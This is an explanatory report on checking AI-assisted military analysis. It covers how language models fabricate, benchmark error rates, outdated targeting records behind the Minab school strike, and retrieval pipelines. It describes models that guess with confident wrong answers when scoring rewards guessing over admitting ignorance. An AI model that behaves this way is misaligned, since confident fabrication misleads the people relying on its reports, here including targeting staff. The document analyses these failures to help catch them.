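# Checking AI-assisted military analysis before decisions: databases, retrieval, cross-checks and human review

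## What AI does in military analysis and how its errors arise

AI-assisted military analysis uses artificial intelligence to help turn raw intelligence into the reports and recommendations on which commanders act. Much of it now runs on language models, which produce text by predicting likely continuations of the text they receive. Armed forces use these models to search archives, summarise incoming reports, merge information from several sources and draft documents. The models save staff time, but they sometimes present false or invented claims as fact, in fluent prose, with no sign of doubt and no source to support them. Such claims are commonly called hallucinations or, more plainly, fabricated content.

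Fabricated content can influence a commander's decision about where to send troops or what to bomb, so military staffs need ways to catch it before it reaches the commander. The right check depends on the model's task and how the error arose.

### From raw report to decision

Intelligence work usually begins with a commander's question: has an enemy brigade moved its air defences? Collectors gather material that might answer it, such as satellite and drone images, intercepted calls, radar tracks and conversations with human sources. Little of this is usable as it comes in. Specialists interpret the images, translate the calls and write up each item as a short report with a date, an origin and some judgement of how reliable it is. An analyst then reads across the reports, compares them with what the databases already hold, decides what to believe where they conflict, and writes an assessment.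 After a supervisor's review the assessment goes to the commander's staff, who set it beside the state of their own forces, the law and the weather. Then the commander decides. (Real staffs loop back constantly, and before a strike officers run extra checks on the proposed target.)

By the time an assessment reaches the commander, several people have reworded the original claim, and the commander rarely sees the original intercept or image. A sentence based on a translation error three steps earlier looks like any other sentence in the assessment.

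Analysts can use language models at most of these steps. For search, MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* reports that Andrew Mapes, the Pentagon's deputy chief digital and AI officer, pointed to a department-wide AI portal that lets staff use repositories they could not use effectively before. Translation is an obvious use, but it is risky because the analyst who reads the English text may be unable to read the original.

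US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, uses AI daily for summary and fusion (merging different kinds of data into one picture). One tool there collected State Department cables and summarised those that affected access, basing or overflight. Another gave the commander a summary of the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five people hours. These details come from a single official's interview with DefenseScoop, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a drafting agent, built by an Army team, that cut the time to write a spot report (a short first notice of an event) from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both officials' figures measure time, so they don't show how often the faster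 output was wrong.

### GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System

GenAI.mil, the portal Mapes had in mind, gives US service members, defence civilians and contractors access to commercial language models. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT in August 2026. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this rollout to 3 million people.

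Having access to GenAI.mil is not the same as using it. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million people had used the portal and about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the total to date, so either the officials were counting different things or Mazol's total was already out of date.

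Neither number measures how much intelligence analysis happens on GenAI.mil. Early users praised it for memos, slides and award packages, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, and Mazol spoke of putting these models on secret and top-secret networks as a future step. BGR also reports an early dispute over accuracy, in which the Pentagon praised the portal for grounding answers in Google search results to protect against hallucinations, while some service members feared that stored web results would introduce bad data.

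The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, is used much closer to the fighting. It takes in data from satellites, drones, radar, other sensors and intelligence reports, and automatically picks out possible targets such as vehicles, installations and weapons stocks, according to *Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek Newsbeast article relaying Reuters. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by late September, after Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, had begun, according to figures from Mazol in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The US Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and a Polish contract followed in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making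 with AI*).

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes around the clock. Much of Maven's input is imagery and sensor data, and soldiers give the final approval for the use of weapons, so the figure does not mean that a language model chose 13,000 targets. The average also does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because staffs prepare many of them well in advance. But somebody has to check the intelligence behind every target, and at about 340 a day there is little time to reread sources.

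### Five kinds of error

In a hypothetical example, an analyst gives a model three documents about a warehouse and asks for a summary. In the first, a human source reports that about a dozen trucks with a relief agency's markings arrived overnight on 3 May. The second is a satellite image from 5 May that shows twelve trucks parked outside. The third is a database entry from 2019 that lists the warehouse as the property of an artillery brigade. A grain merchant bought the building in 2021, but nobody updated the entry.

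| Kind of error | What the summary states | What is wrong | A check that can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The brigade's commander visited on 4 May. | No document mentions a visit. | Look for the fact in the documents and the official database. |
| Unsupported inference | The brigade is preparing to move missiles. | The documents show trucks and give no hint of missiles. | Retrace the step from evidence to conclusion. |
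| Wrong attribution | Satellite imagery shows the trucks arriving overnight. | Only the human source reported the arrival. | Open the cited document and compare. |
| Omission | Nothing about the relief agency's markings. | The markings change what the trucks probably mean. | Read or search the sources without the summary as a guide. |
| Stale record | The warehouse belongs to an artillery brigade. | The entry was once correct and no longer is. | Check the entry's date and look at the place again. |

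An invented fact, an unsupported inference and a wrong attribution are all fabrication, because in each case the model adds a fact, a conclusion or a link between a claim and its source that the documents do not contain. A model that never fabricated anything would still omit important details and repeat outdated records. A summary that leaves out the relief markings may consist entirely of true, well-sourced sentences, and one that repeats the 2019 entry is faithful to its material. Outdated records became a public issue after the 2026 strike at Minab, in Iran.

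One check therefore cannot catch every error. A reviewer who opens the cited document will spot a wrong attribution within a minute, but an omission leaves no sentence to look up. A reviewer who only compares the summary with its documents will always accept the claim about the warehouse's owner, because the same claim appears in the document.

Wrong attribution can do real harm, though it may look like the mildest of the five errors. If a report wrongly credits satellite imagery with showing the overnight arrival, a commander who then hears the same from the human source will believe that two independent sources confirm it when there is only one.

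Unsupported inferences are the hardest errors to guard against, partly because a claim that the sources do not support may still turn out to be true, and partly because most of an analyst's work is inference. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, described a hypothetical case in MeriTalk's article in which an AI system reads maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, and works out which units will face readiness problems in the next 60 days. No single document contains that assessment. Lee was concerned about secrecy, but the case also shows why accuracy is hard to check. A filter that removed every statement not found in the documents would remove the useful assessment along with unfounded ones, so someone has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

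### Why models fabricate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of fabrication in two parts, one for each stage of a model's training.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate the statistics of a huge body of text. One might expect that a model with nothing but true sentences in its training text would produce nothing but true sentences. Kalai and colleagues prove that it would not, and they do it by way of a yes-or-no question. Take a pile of plausible statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them random false ones, and sort the valid from the invalid. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Now, a model that generates only true statements has to keep its probability away from the false ones,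 which means that it must also sort well. Where it sorts badly, it will generate errors, at roughly twice the rate:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of false ones. Their ratio is tiny wherever there are many ways to be wrong. For a birthday, 364 wrong dates stand against one right date. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: the gap between the probability that the model gives to all the statements above the threshold and the share that those statements have in the training text. Standard pretraining pushes this gap towards zero, so neither subtraction does much to loosen the bound.

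The remaining factor, the misclassification rate, depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but they can't work out a person's birthday from other text if the training text lacks it. For such arbitrary facts, the proof yields a rule of thumb that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

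Applying this to military work is an analogy, but a close one. The name of a new battalion commander, the grid reference of a launcher and the number of boats at a pier are all one-off facts that follow no pattern, and many of them are newer than the training text or were never public. General statements about how air defences work appear in that text thousands of times. A model may therefore be reliable on doctrine but unreliable on the particulars that a targeting officer needs.

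Kalai and colleagues state that fabrication is not inevitable. Their bound applies to models fresh from pretraining. A system that used a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate, but it would be of little use for writing a summary.

Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists through post-training, the later stage in which developers try to make a model helpful and truthful, because of how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language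 version of the argument, compares this to a multiple-choice test on which a blank answer guarantees a zero.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper published in Nature, added an experiment. Four leading models answered the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who looked only at the accuracy score would have rejected it. When the instructions stated a penalty for wrong answers, the safeguarded version scored higher at every penalty.

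That experiment partly supports the claim about incentives, because it shows that ordinary scoring favours the model that guesses. No one has measured how much of the fabrication in any given product comes from this rather than from gaps or errors in the training text. Most of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which sells language models and has some interest in attributing part of the problem to other people's tests. That interest does not affect whether the proof about pretraining is valid.

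### How testers count errors, and what current models score

Before measuring a model's error rate, testers have to decide whether to count false claims or reports that contain them. Suppose a model writes a report with 40 factual claims, each with a 2% chance of being false. The error rate per claim is 2%, but if the errors are independent, the chance that the report contains at least one false claim is about 55%. Both figures are accurate, so a vendor can be expected to quote the lower one and a critic the higher one.

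The tester must also decide whether to count a statement as an error when it is false or when no source supports it. These standards can give different results. In the warehouse example, the sentence about the artillery brigade is supported by a source but false, and an unsupported inference can happen to be true. Kalai and colleagues note both definitions, but they can treat them alike only because their proof assumes error-free training text, whereas a military database may contain errors.

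A model's error rate also depends on which questions are counted. The website Live in the Future lists 2026 scores on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It gives a "hallucination rate" of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It also reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly. Both GPT-5.5 figures can be true because Artificial Analysis counts only the questions a model failed to get right, and the hallucination rate is the share of those where it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know. GPT-5.5 therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions. That is about 39% of the questions it attempted.

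So one model on one test has an error rate of 37%, 39% or 86%, depending on the denominator. Live in the Future confuses these denominators when it divides the 86% hallucination rate by the 57% accuracy and reports about 1.5 false answers for every correct one. The ratio is nearer 0.65. The site is a secondary source and marks the other two models' accuracy as approximate, so the same calculation would be unreliable for them. The gap between the three hallucination rates is still informative. When GPT-5.5 lacks the right answer, it nearly always gives a wrong one, while Claude Opus 4.7 does so about a third of the time.

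The Nature experiment provides a second baseline, using somewhat older models (Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5). In one condition, the prompt set scoring equivalent to one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and minus three for a wrong answer. Under that scoring, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues report that all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. More than a quarter of the answers each model gave were therefore wrong, even though the prompt stated the scoring.

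These rates are for hard questions. SimpleQA, for example, includes a question about the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The rates are not evidence that a model would get a quarter of an ordinary staff summary wrong. An analyst usually gives the model documents to work from, which reduces its need to guess. But the model can then misattribute claims, omit information or repeat outdated records, and neither test measures those errors.

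## Authoritative databases and the problem of outdated records

The obvious way to catch an invented fact is to look it up. If a model writes that an artillery brigade owns a warehouse, an analyst can check the owner in the warehouse's official entry. Armed forces keep authoritative databases for this purpose, with one designated for each kind of fact. But the check is only as accurate as the entry, and an entry about a building or a unit can go out of date without any visible sign.

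### How a record enters the database

The main US database on foreign armed forces is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs it. It holds what the agency calls foundational military intelligence, which covers the capabilities of other countries' forces and infrastructure such as bases and ports.

In *Defense Intelligence* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described three roles that organisations have in relation to the database. Contributors supply the raw material, including imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and intercepted communications from the National Security Agency. Producers write the official records. They include the defence intelligence agencies, the armed services' intelligence centres and the combatant commands, which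 are the headquarters that run US operations in each part of the world. Consumers read the records, often through other software. One organisation can have more than one role.

Policy lets only certain producers create or change MIDB records in a given subject area. The restriction makes sense because hundreds of intelligence, planning and operations systems draw on MIDB, and a careless edit would reach all of them. Suppose an imagery analyst notices that a barracks has become a hospital. If the analyst's organisation has authority over that kind of record, someone there can weigh the image against other reporting and enter the change, mostly by hand. Otherwise, the analyst has to persuade an organisation with that authority to make the change.

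Published accounts give much more detail on who may write a record than on how much evidence an entry needs or how soon someone must review it. The evidence can come from any source, including satellite pictures, intercepted signals and informants. ClearanceJobs (2023) gives the example of a record containing a satellite photo with a spreadsheet. Such a record describes the place on the day of the photo and stays unchanged until someone opens it again.

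Planners use these records to build target lists. They also keep no-strike lists of places that forces must not attack, such as schools and hospitals. Bloomberg reporters read the Pentagon's non-public targeting doctrine, which was revised in April 2026. It still designates MIDB as the national database for all target and no-strike lists, according to their report, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. If an entry wrongly lists a school as a naval base, planners may propose it as a target, and the school will not be on the no-strike list unless someone has entered it separately.

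### The delayed replacement

GAO found in 2020 that MIDB could no longer meet the demands on it. The database lacked the capacity for all the information forces needed, held nothing on cyberspace or space, and could show an enemy's units only as a static picture. In 2018, DIA had begun work on a successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). DIA planned for MARS to take in data automatically, follow forces as they move, and use publicly available information, which MIDB does not contain.

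GAO mainly criticised DIA for having no comprehensive plan for consulting the many organisations that would depend on MARS. Some could not tell whether their feedback was changing anything. GAO also raised two more direct risks to accuracy. DIA wanted to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update a record, but it was unclear how the agency would check the quality of all those records promptly. DIA also hoped to automate much of the work, but the technology for validating the algorithms in a way that analysts could follow was still immature.

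The schedule slipped repeatedly. In November 2023, DIA's director promised first use in spring 2024 and full operation in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2023). A year later, full operation had moved to 2026, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024). In Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*, the head of the MARS programme office then gave early 2026 as the date and said MIDB would retire at that point. By June 2026, both systems were running, the full changeover was years behind schedule, and authoritative targeting data still came from MIDB.

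The delay mattered because it kept planners on MIDB, and DIA had decided to make only limited software fixes to that database while it waited for the replacement. Delivering MARS on time might not have solved the problem, because moving old records into new software does not update them. Straight Arrow News reported that the outdated intelligence on Iranian targets was in both databases.

### The strike on the school in Minab

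On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike killed more children than any other US targeting error this century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The Pentagon had not released its investigation when Bloomberg and CNN published the accounts that follow. Both relied on anonymous officials, so outsiders cannot yet check most of what is known about the targeting process. The satellite images are firmer evidence because anyone can buy them.

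In 2013 the school shared a compound with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The US record continued to classify the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst reviewing possible future targets noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to MIDB, and the remark never reached a commander. The Los Angeles Times also reported that at least two systems analysts use to record remarks on imagery have historically lacked that link. The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst told one other person the building looked like a school.

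People reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the targeting database. The New York Times also reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019, after the fence had gone up and the play markings had appeared. If that date is right and the imagery was sharp enough, it already showed a school, so its age alone cannot explain why everyone missed it. Reviewers may see a naval facility simply because the file is labelled as one.

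In late February the White House demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on the target list drawn up by US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for the Middle East. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in past wars, but with Maven they did much of that work in several minutes.

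CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development software had alerts prompting users to re-verify old records. As Aydogan (2026) relayed, much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than 10 years old because analysts had not managed to update every record in time. They had updated records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites, such as the school, until later. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes despite the alerts, and two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. Officials neither confirmed nor denied this account.

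Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear where they got that idea, though users of such software often form their own notions of what it does. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was mainly responsible for data quality.

Human reviewers approved the target. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally examine a target before a launch, and they remained highly confident throughout that the site was military, according to The New Indian Express, which relayed later parts of the Bloomberg report. Nobody from the team that specialises in preventing civilian harm looked at the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's staff cuts had reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one, and planners had also decided to leave such teams out. It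 is unknown whether that team would have questioned the target. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it is also unclear whether Centcom's commander ordered target vetting, an optional extra review of the intelligence.

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles then struck the building and its grounds.

The CNN and Bloomberg accounts emphasise different failures. In CNN's version, commanders knew that the records were old and went ahead. In Bloomberg's, people were confident in the classification, and some assumed that software would have warned them of a problem. Both could be true, even of the same person, because a planner may know that a record is ten years old and still assume that the site is a naval base. But the remedy depends on which failure mattered more. A better warning would help if people lacked one, but commanders who dismissed the warnings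 they had would probably dismiss better ones too.

### Death tolls, investigations and official replies

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, 182 people in all. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. In September, Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that Iranian authorities had told The New York Times that at least 175 people died. Human Rights Watch also reviewed lists of victims and matched some of the names with details on body bags and caskets.

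On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible. Centcom officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data that DIA supplied. An Air Force general from outside Centcom then led a fuller investigation and submitted it in April.

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, even though other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have learned from it. The Pentagon had also not asked DIA for the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts go back through all the imagery and other intelligence. But a US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that it took longer because the failures went back years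 and involved several layers of the system.

In mid-October Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report on the Iran school strike until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress were working on provisions to force its release, but it seems not to have been released by late November. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), published on 26 November, reported former officials' view that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, while the people around them may have been unable to keep up.

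The Pentagon says publicly that the incident remains under investigation. A senior administration official added that the United States does not target civilians, and President Trump has said that nobody may ever be able to establish what happened. According to the Los Angeles Times report, Palantir says it is not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for detecting flaws in that data, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

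In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, as the laws of war require. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Its report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

### Why tests for fabrication would have missed the error

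The claim that the Minab building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard had once been true, and the official database still contained it. The error therefore came from an outdated record, not from a person or machine inventing the claim. As with the warehouse's outdated entry, checking the claim against its source would have wrongly confirmed it, and so would asking a second model that worked from the same database.

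How much AI contributed is less certain. According to earlier reports relayed by The Decoder, Anthropic's language model Claude worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New Indian Express points out that the published reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. The accounts support the more limited conclusion that Maven moved an old entry through the early stages of targeting very quickly, along with a great many others, and that some users thought it was also checking the entries.

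Faster planning made the old entry more dangerous. When planning took hours or days, staff might notice a problem by chance, but a shorter process removes that possibility unless someone adds a check. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the systems' main purpose is to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

### How fast records go out of date

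Records that are never updated become a problem even when sites rarely change. Suppose that 2% of the sites in a database change their use each year (an invented figure). The probability that a site keeps the same use for ten years is then 0.98^10, or about 82%. Out of 1,000 records left untouched for that long, about 183 would be wrong.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate and on how long nobody has looked:

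| Share of sites that change use each year | Wrong records per 1,000 after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 | 49 | 95 |
| 2% | 96 | 183 | 332 |
| 5% | 226 | 401 | 642 |

Real rates vary with the kind of site, since an airfield is hard to convert, while a rented office or a spare barracks can change hands in a month. The calculation also assumes that sites change independently, which is wrong when a government closes many bases at once. Most changed sites do not become schools, but if one in ten of the 183 now housed civilians, the database would still mark about 18 such places per 1,000 records as military.

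The example shows that checking a sample of records would give false comfort. If 2% of entries go out of date each year, more than four out of five ten-year-old entries are still correct, so an analyst who looks up a handful will usually find them in order and conclude that the database is sound. The example does not estimate how many of the first day's targets in Iran were wrong, because nobody has published how many were based on ten-year-old records or how many of those sites had changed.

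### Keeping records current

The simplest remedy is to give each record an expiry date. If 2% of sites change each year, a record has a 5% chance of being wrong after about two and a half years. A command that sets 5% as its limit would have to re-check each record at least that often, which requires about 400 reviews a year for every 1,000 sites.

CNN's account suggests that a date alone is not enough, because commanders proceeded despite the alerts. An expiry date would be more effective if expired records came off the target list until someone re-verified them, or if a commander had to sign by name for each exception. The date would also have to show when someone last examined the place. Several people had reviewed the Minab building since 2019, and if each review had reset the date without correcting the entry, the record would have looked current.

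When a war begins before the reviews are finished, a strict rule leaves a commander who has to attack the following week with few usable targets and a strong motive to ask for exceptions. In the mid-2010s, some US targeting data on Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical information alone took more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times. The reviews have to be done in peacetime, on countries that nobody is currently worried about. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, described targeting as a neglected career field and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing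 to verify its intelligence.

Linking the systems would address the failure of 2019 more directly. In its doctrine, the Pentagon calls for targeting staff to share data in standard form and not to rely on local databases, but concedes that no single solution has emerged. Even with a link, which would only carry the remark to MIDB, someone with authority over the entry would still have to read the remark, judge it and change the classification. DIA's plan to let anyone in defence intelligence edit MARS would remove that bottleneck, but it would raise the quality problem that GAO identified. A compromise would be to let any analyst mark a record as disputed and leave the correction to the responsible producer. The mark would appear with the record in every target list. In 2019, adding it would have taken one analyst a few seconds, and every later reviewer would have seen that the record was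 disputed.

Some targeting specialists told Bloomberg it might also help if software compared each target with public maps and flagged any mismatch for a person to examine. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Minab school appeared on Google Maps and had its own website. If so, even a crude comparison would have had a good chance of catching the error.

Such a tool will not catch everything. Of the same 1,000 ten-year-old records, 183 are wrong. If the comparison flagged 60% of the changed sites and wrongly flagged 5% of the unchanged ones, it would produce about 110 correct flags and 41 false alarms. Staff would examine 151 sites instead of 1,000, but 73 wrong records would remain among the 849 that passed, and staff might trust those 849 more than before. Public maps also have gaps and errors, and an enemy could add a false school to one to protect a real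 base.

When staff are limited, the order in which they update records matters as much as the tools they use. Analysts preparing for the Iran war refreshed mobile and higher-threat sites first, which makes sense if the main worry is that a launcher has moved and the missile will hit empty ground. The risk with a fixed building is that it may have new occupants. A command that cared most about avoiding civilian deaths would start with fixed sites near homes and schools, and with former military buildings that now have their own gate onto the street. The civilian-harm teams used to do part of this work, since their reviews included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target.

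### Whether AI can reduce these errors

AI could help because MIDB depends on people opening records one at a time, and there are too few people to do this. Software can compare every entry with new imagery, public maps and analysts' remarks each night. It could also find old remarks that nobody acted on, if it had access to the tool where they were stored. GAO's description of MARS already included functions for detecting anomalies.

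Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-review the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg, in the report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that these functions have already caught some anomalies. The Pentagon introduced a similar AI effort in June. *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, a New Republic article about the cuts to the civilian-harm teams, quotes a defence official who claimed that Maven gives civilians a "better layer of protection".

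There is little evidence so far. The person who described Palantir's new functions did not say how many records the functions had examined, how many of the anomalies were real, or how many wrong records the functions had missed. In a fair test, analysts would use fresh imagery to establish what each site in a few thousand old records is now, then count how many of the changes the software finds and how many false alarms it raises. Such a test would be easy to design, but nobody has published one for Maven.

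The outcome would depend largely on which sources the software can access. A re-check has a real chance of catching a case like Minab if it includes recent imagery, public maps and the remarks stored in other tools, but is unlikely to find an error if it uses only the entry and the old picture attached to it. Palantir has not said publicly which of these sources the new functions use.

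## Retrieval systems that tie answers to documents

Much of what an intelligence staff knows is in prose that doesn't fit into database fields, such as daily summaries, image reports and notes on intercepted calls. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model draw on that prose. Software searches a document collection for relevant passages, then gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. The method helps most with isolated facts, such as a commander's name, because the model can copy them from a document instead of guessing.

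Magesh, Surani and colleagues compare RAG to an open-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). Like candidates in such an exam, retrieval systems sometimes consult the wrong source or misread the right one.

### One question, step by step

Suppose that on 14 June an analyst asks where the 14th Brigade's air-defence battery is. (All the names and reports here are fictional.) The archive holds 40,000 reports, and four of them matter:

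- A weekly summary of 2 June puts the battery at Velm bridge.
- In an intercepted call of 9 June, an officer says that "the umbrellas go to the sawmill tonight".
- A note from the previous year explains that this brigade's officers call their launchers umbrellas.
- An image report of 11 June shows launch vehicles beside a sawmill at Harsk.

The battery has therefore moved to Harsk, and a good system would find that out.

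Before anyone asks a question, software splits every report into passages of a few hundred words, because search works better on short passages about one topic than on long reports covering many. The split can separate a fact from the details that qualify it. For example, a weekly summary might give its date and the brigade's name on page one but mention an air-defence battery on page seven. The stored passage would then read "The air-defence battery remains at Velm bridge", without the date or brigade. Copying the title, date and unit onto every passage solves this if someone filled in those fields correctly.

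The software then indexes the passages by computing an embedding for each one. An embedding is a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with passages of similar meaning close together. The software learned to assign these positions mostly from ordinary text, where umbrellas are associated with rain, so it places the intercept far from anything about air defence. Unit numbers cause the opposite problem, because passages about the 14th Brigade and the 41st Brigade get almost the same position. A keyword index, which matches exact words, can separate the two brigades, but a search for "air defence" would still miss the intercept about umbrellas.

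Magesh and colleagues found a mix-up of this sort in Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool. When they asked it about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case decided by another judge. It probably did so because the document used the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's name was William Luther.

The software also computes an embedding for the analyst's question and returns the nearest passages, perhaps twenty. It returns twenty even if none is useful, since some passages are always nearest. Here the list includes the Velm bridge passage, several reports on the 41st Brigade and some general doctrine, but not the intercept. To retrieve the intercept, the system would have to find the note on slang first and then search again for umbrellas.

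A single search can't do that. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer systems in which the model searches repeatedly, basing each query on the results so far. Such a system would have a fair chance of finding the intercept. It could also compound a mistake, because a wrong guess in the first search affects every later one.

Next, a slower model re-ranks the twenty passages by comparing each with the question, and keeps the best five. Re-rankers usually score relevance, and a relevant passage may not contain the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave its name to the "Page Not Found" error. A passage on the causes of 404 errors is highly relevant but doesn't name the laboratory. The Velm bridge passage is more dangerous because it names a battery and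 a place, so it looks like an answer. The re-ranker will put it first unless it also uses the date, which the splitting step may have removed.

The software then pastes the five passages into the prompt. Pasting in fifty may not be safer, because models often overlook material in the middle of a long prompt, as Mishra and colleagues note. More text may also add little. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raised the limit on supplied text from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in three test sets, and the share of questions that the text could answer barely changed.

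The model now answers that the battery is at Velm bridge, citing the weekly summary of 2 June. The citation is genuine and the passage supports the claim, but the battery left a week later. A more careful answer would be that the summary placed the battery at Velm bridge on 2 June and that the search found no later report. This answer uses the same passage but shows the commander's staff how old the evidence is.

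The last safeguard is abstention, where the system withholds an answer. A simple system abstains when even its best passage scores low for relevance, but the Velm bridge passage scores high. An abstention rule would help here only if it checked whether a twelve-day-old position is recent enough for a battery that can move overnight.

### Compartments, jargon and thin reporting

The image report from Harsk would have settled the question, but the analyst isn't cleared to see it. It belongs to a compartment, a category of secret material that requires separate approval for each reader. The software has to remove such reports before passing anything to the model, which could otherwise paraphrase them in its answer. The analyst gets a well-cited answer with no sign that anything is missing. A colleague with wider access could ask the same question and get a different answer, Harsk, with equally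 good citations.

If the system warns an analyst about hidden reports on the 14th Brigade's battery but not on its neighbour's, the analyst can infer that someone has sensitive information about the first battery. A standard caveat on every answer would reveal nothing, but readers would soon stop noticing it. A better option is for the system to alert the compartment's custodian, who can decide whether to contact the analyst. That takes time, so someone with wider access should ask the question again before a serious decision.

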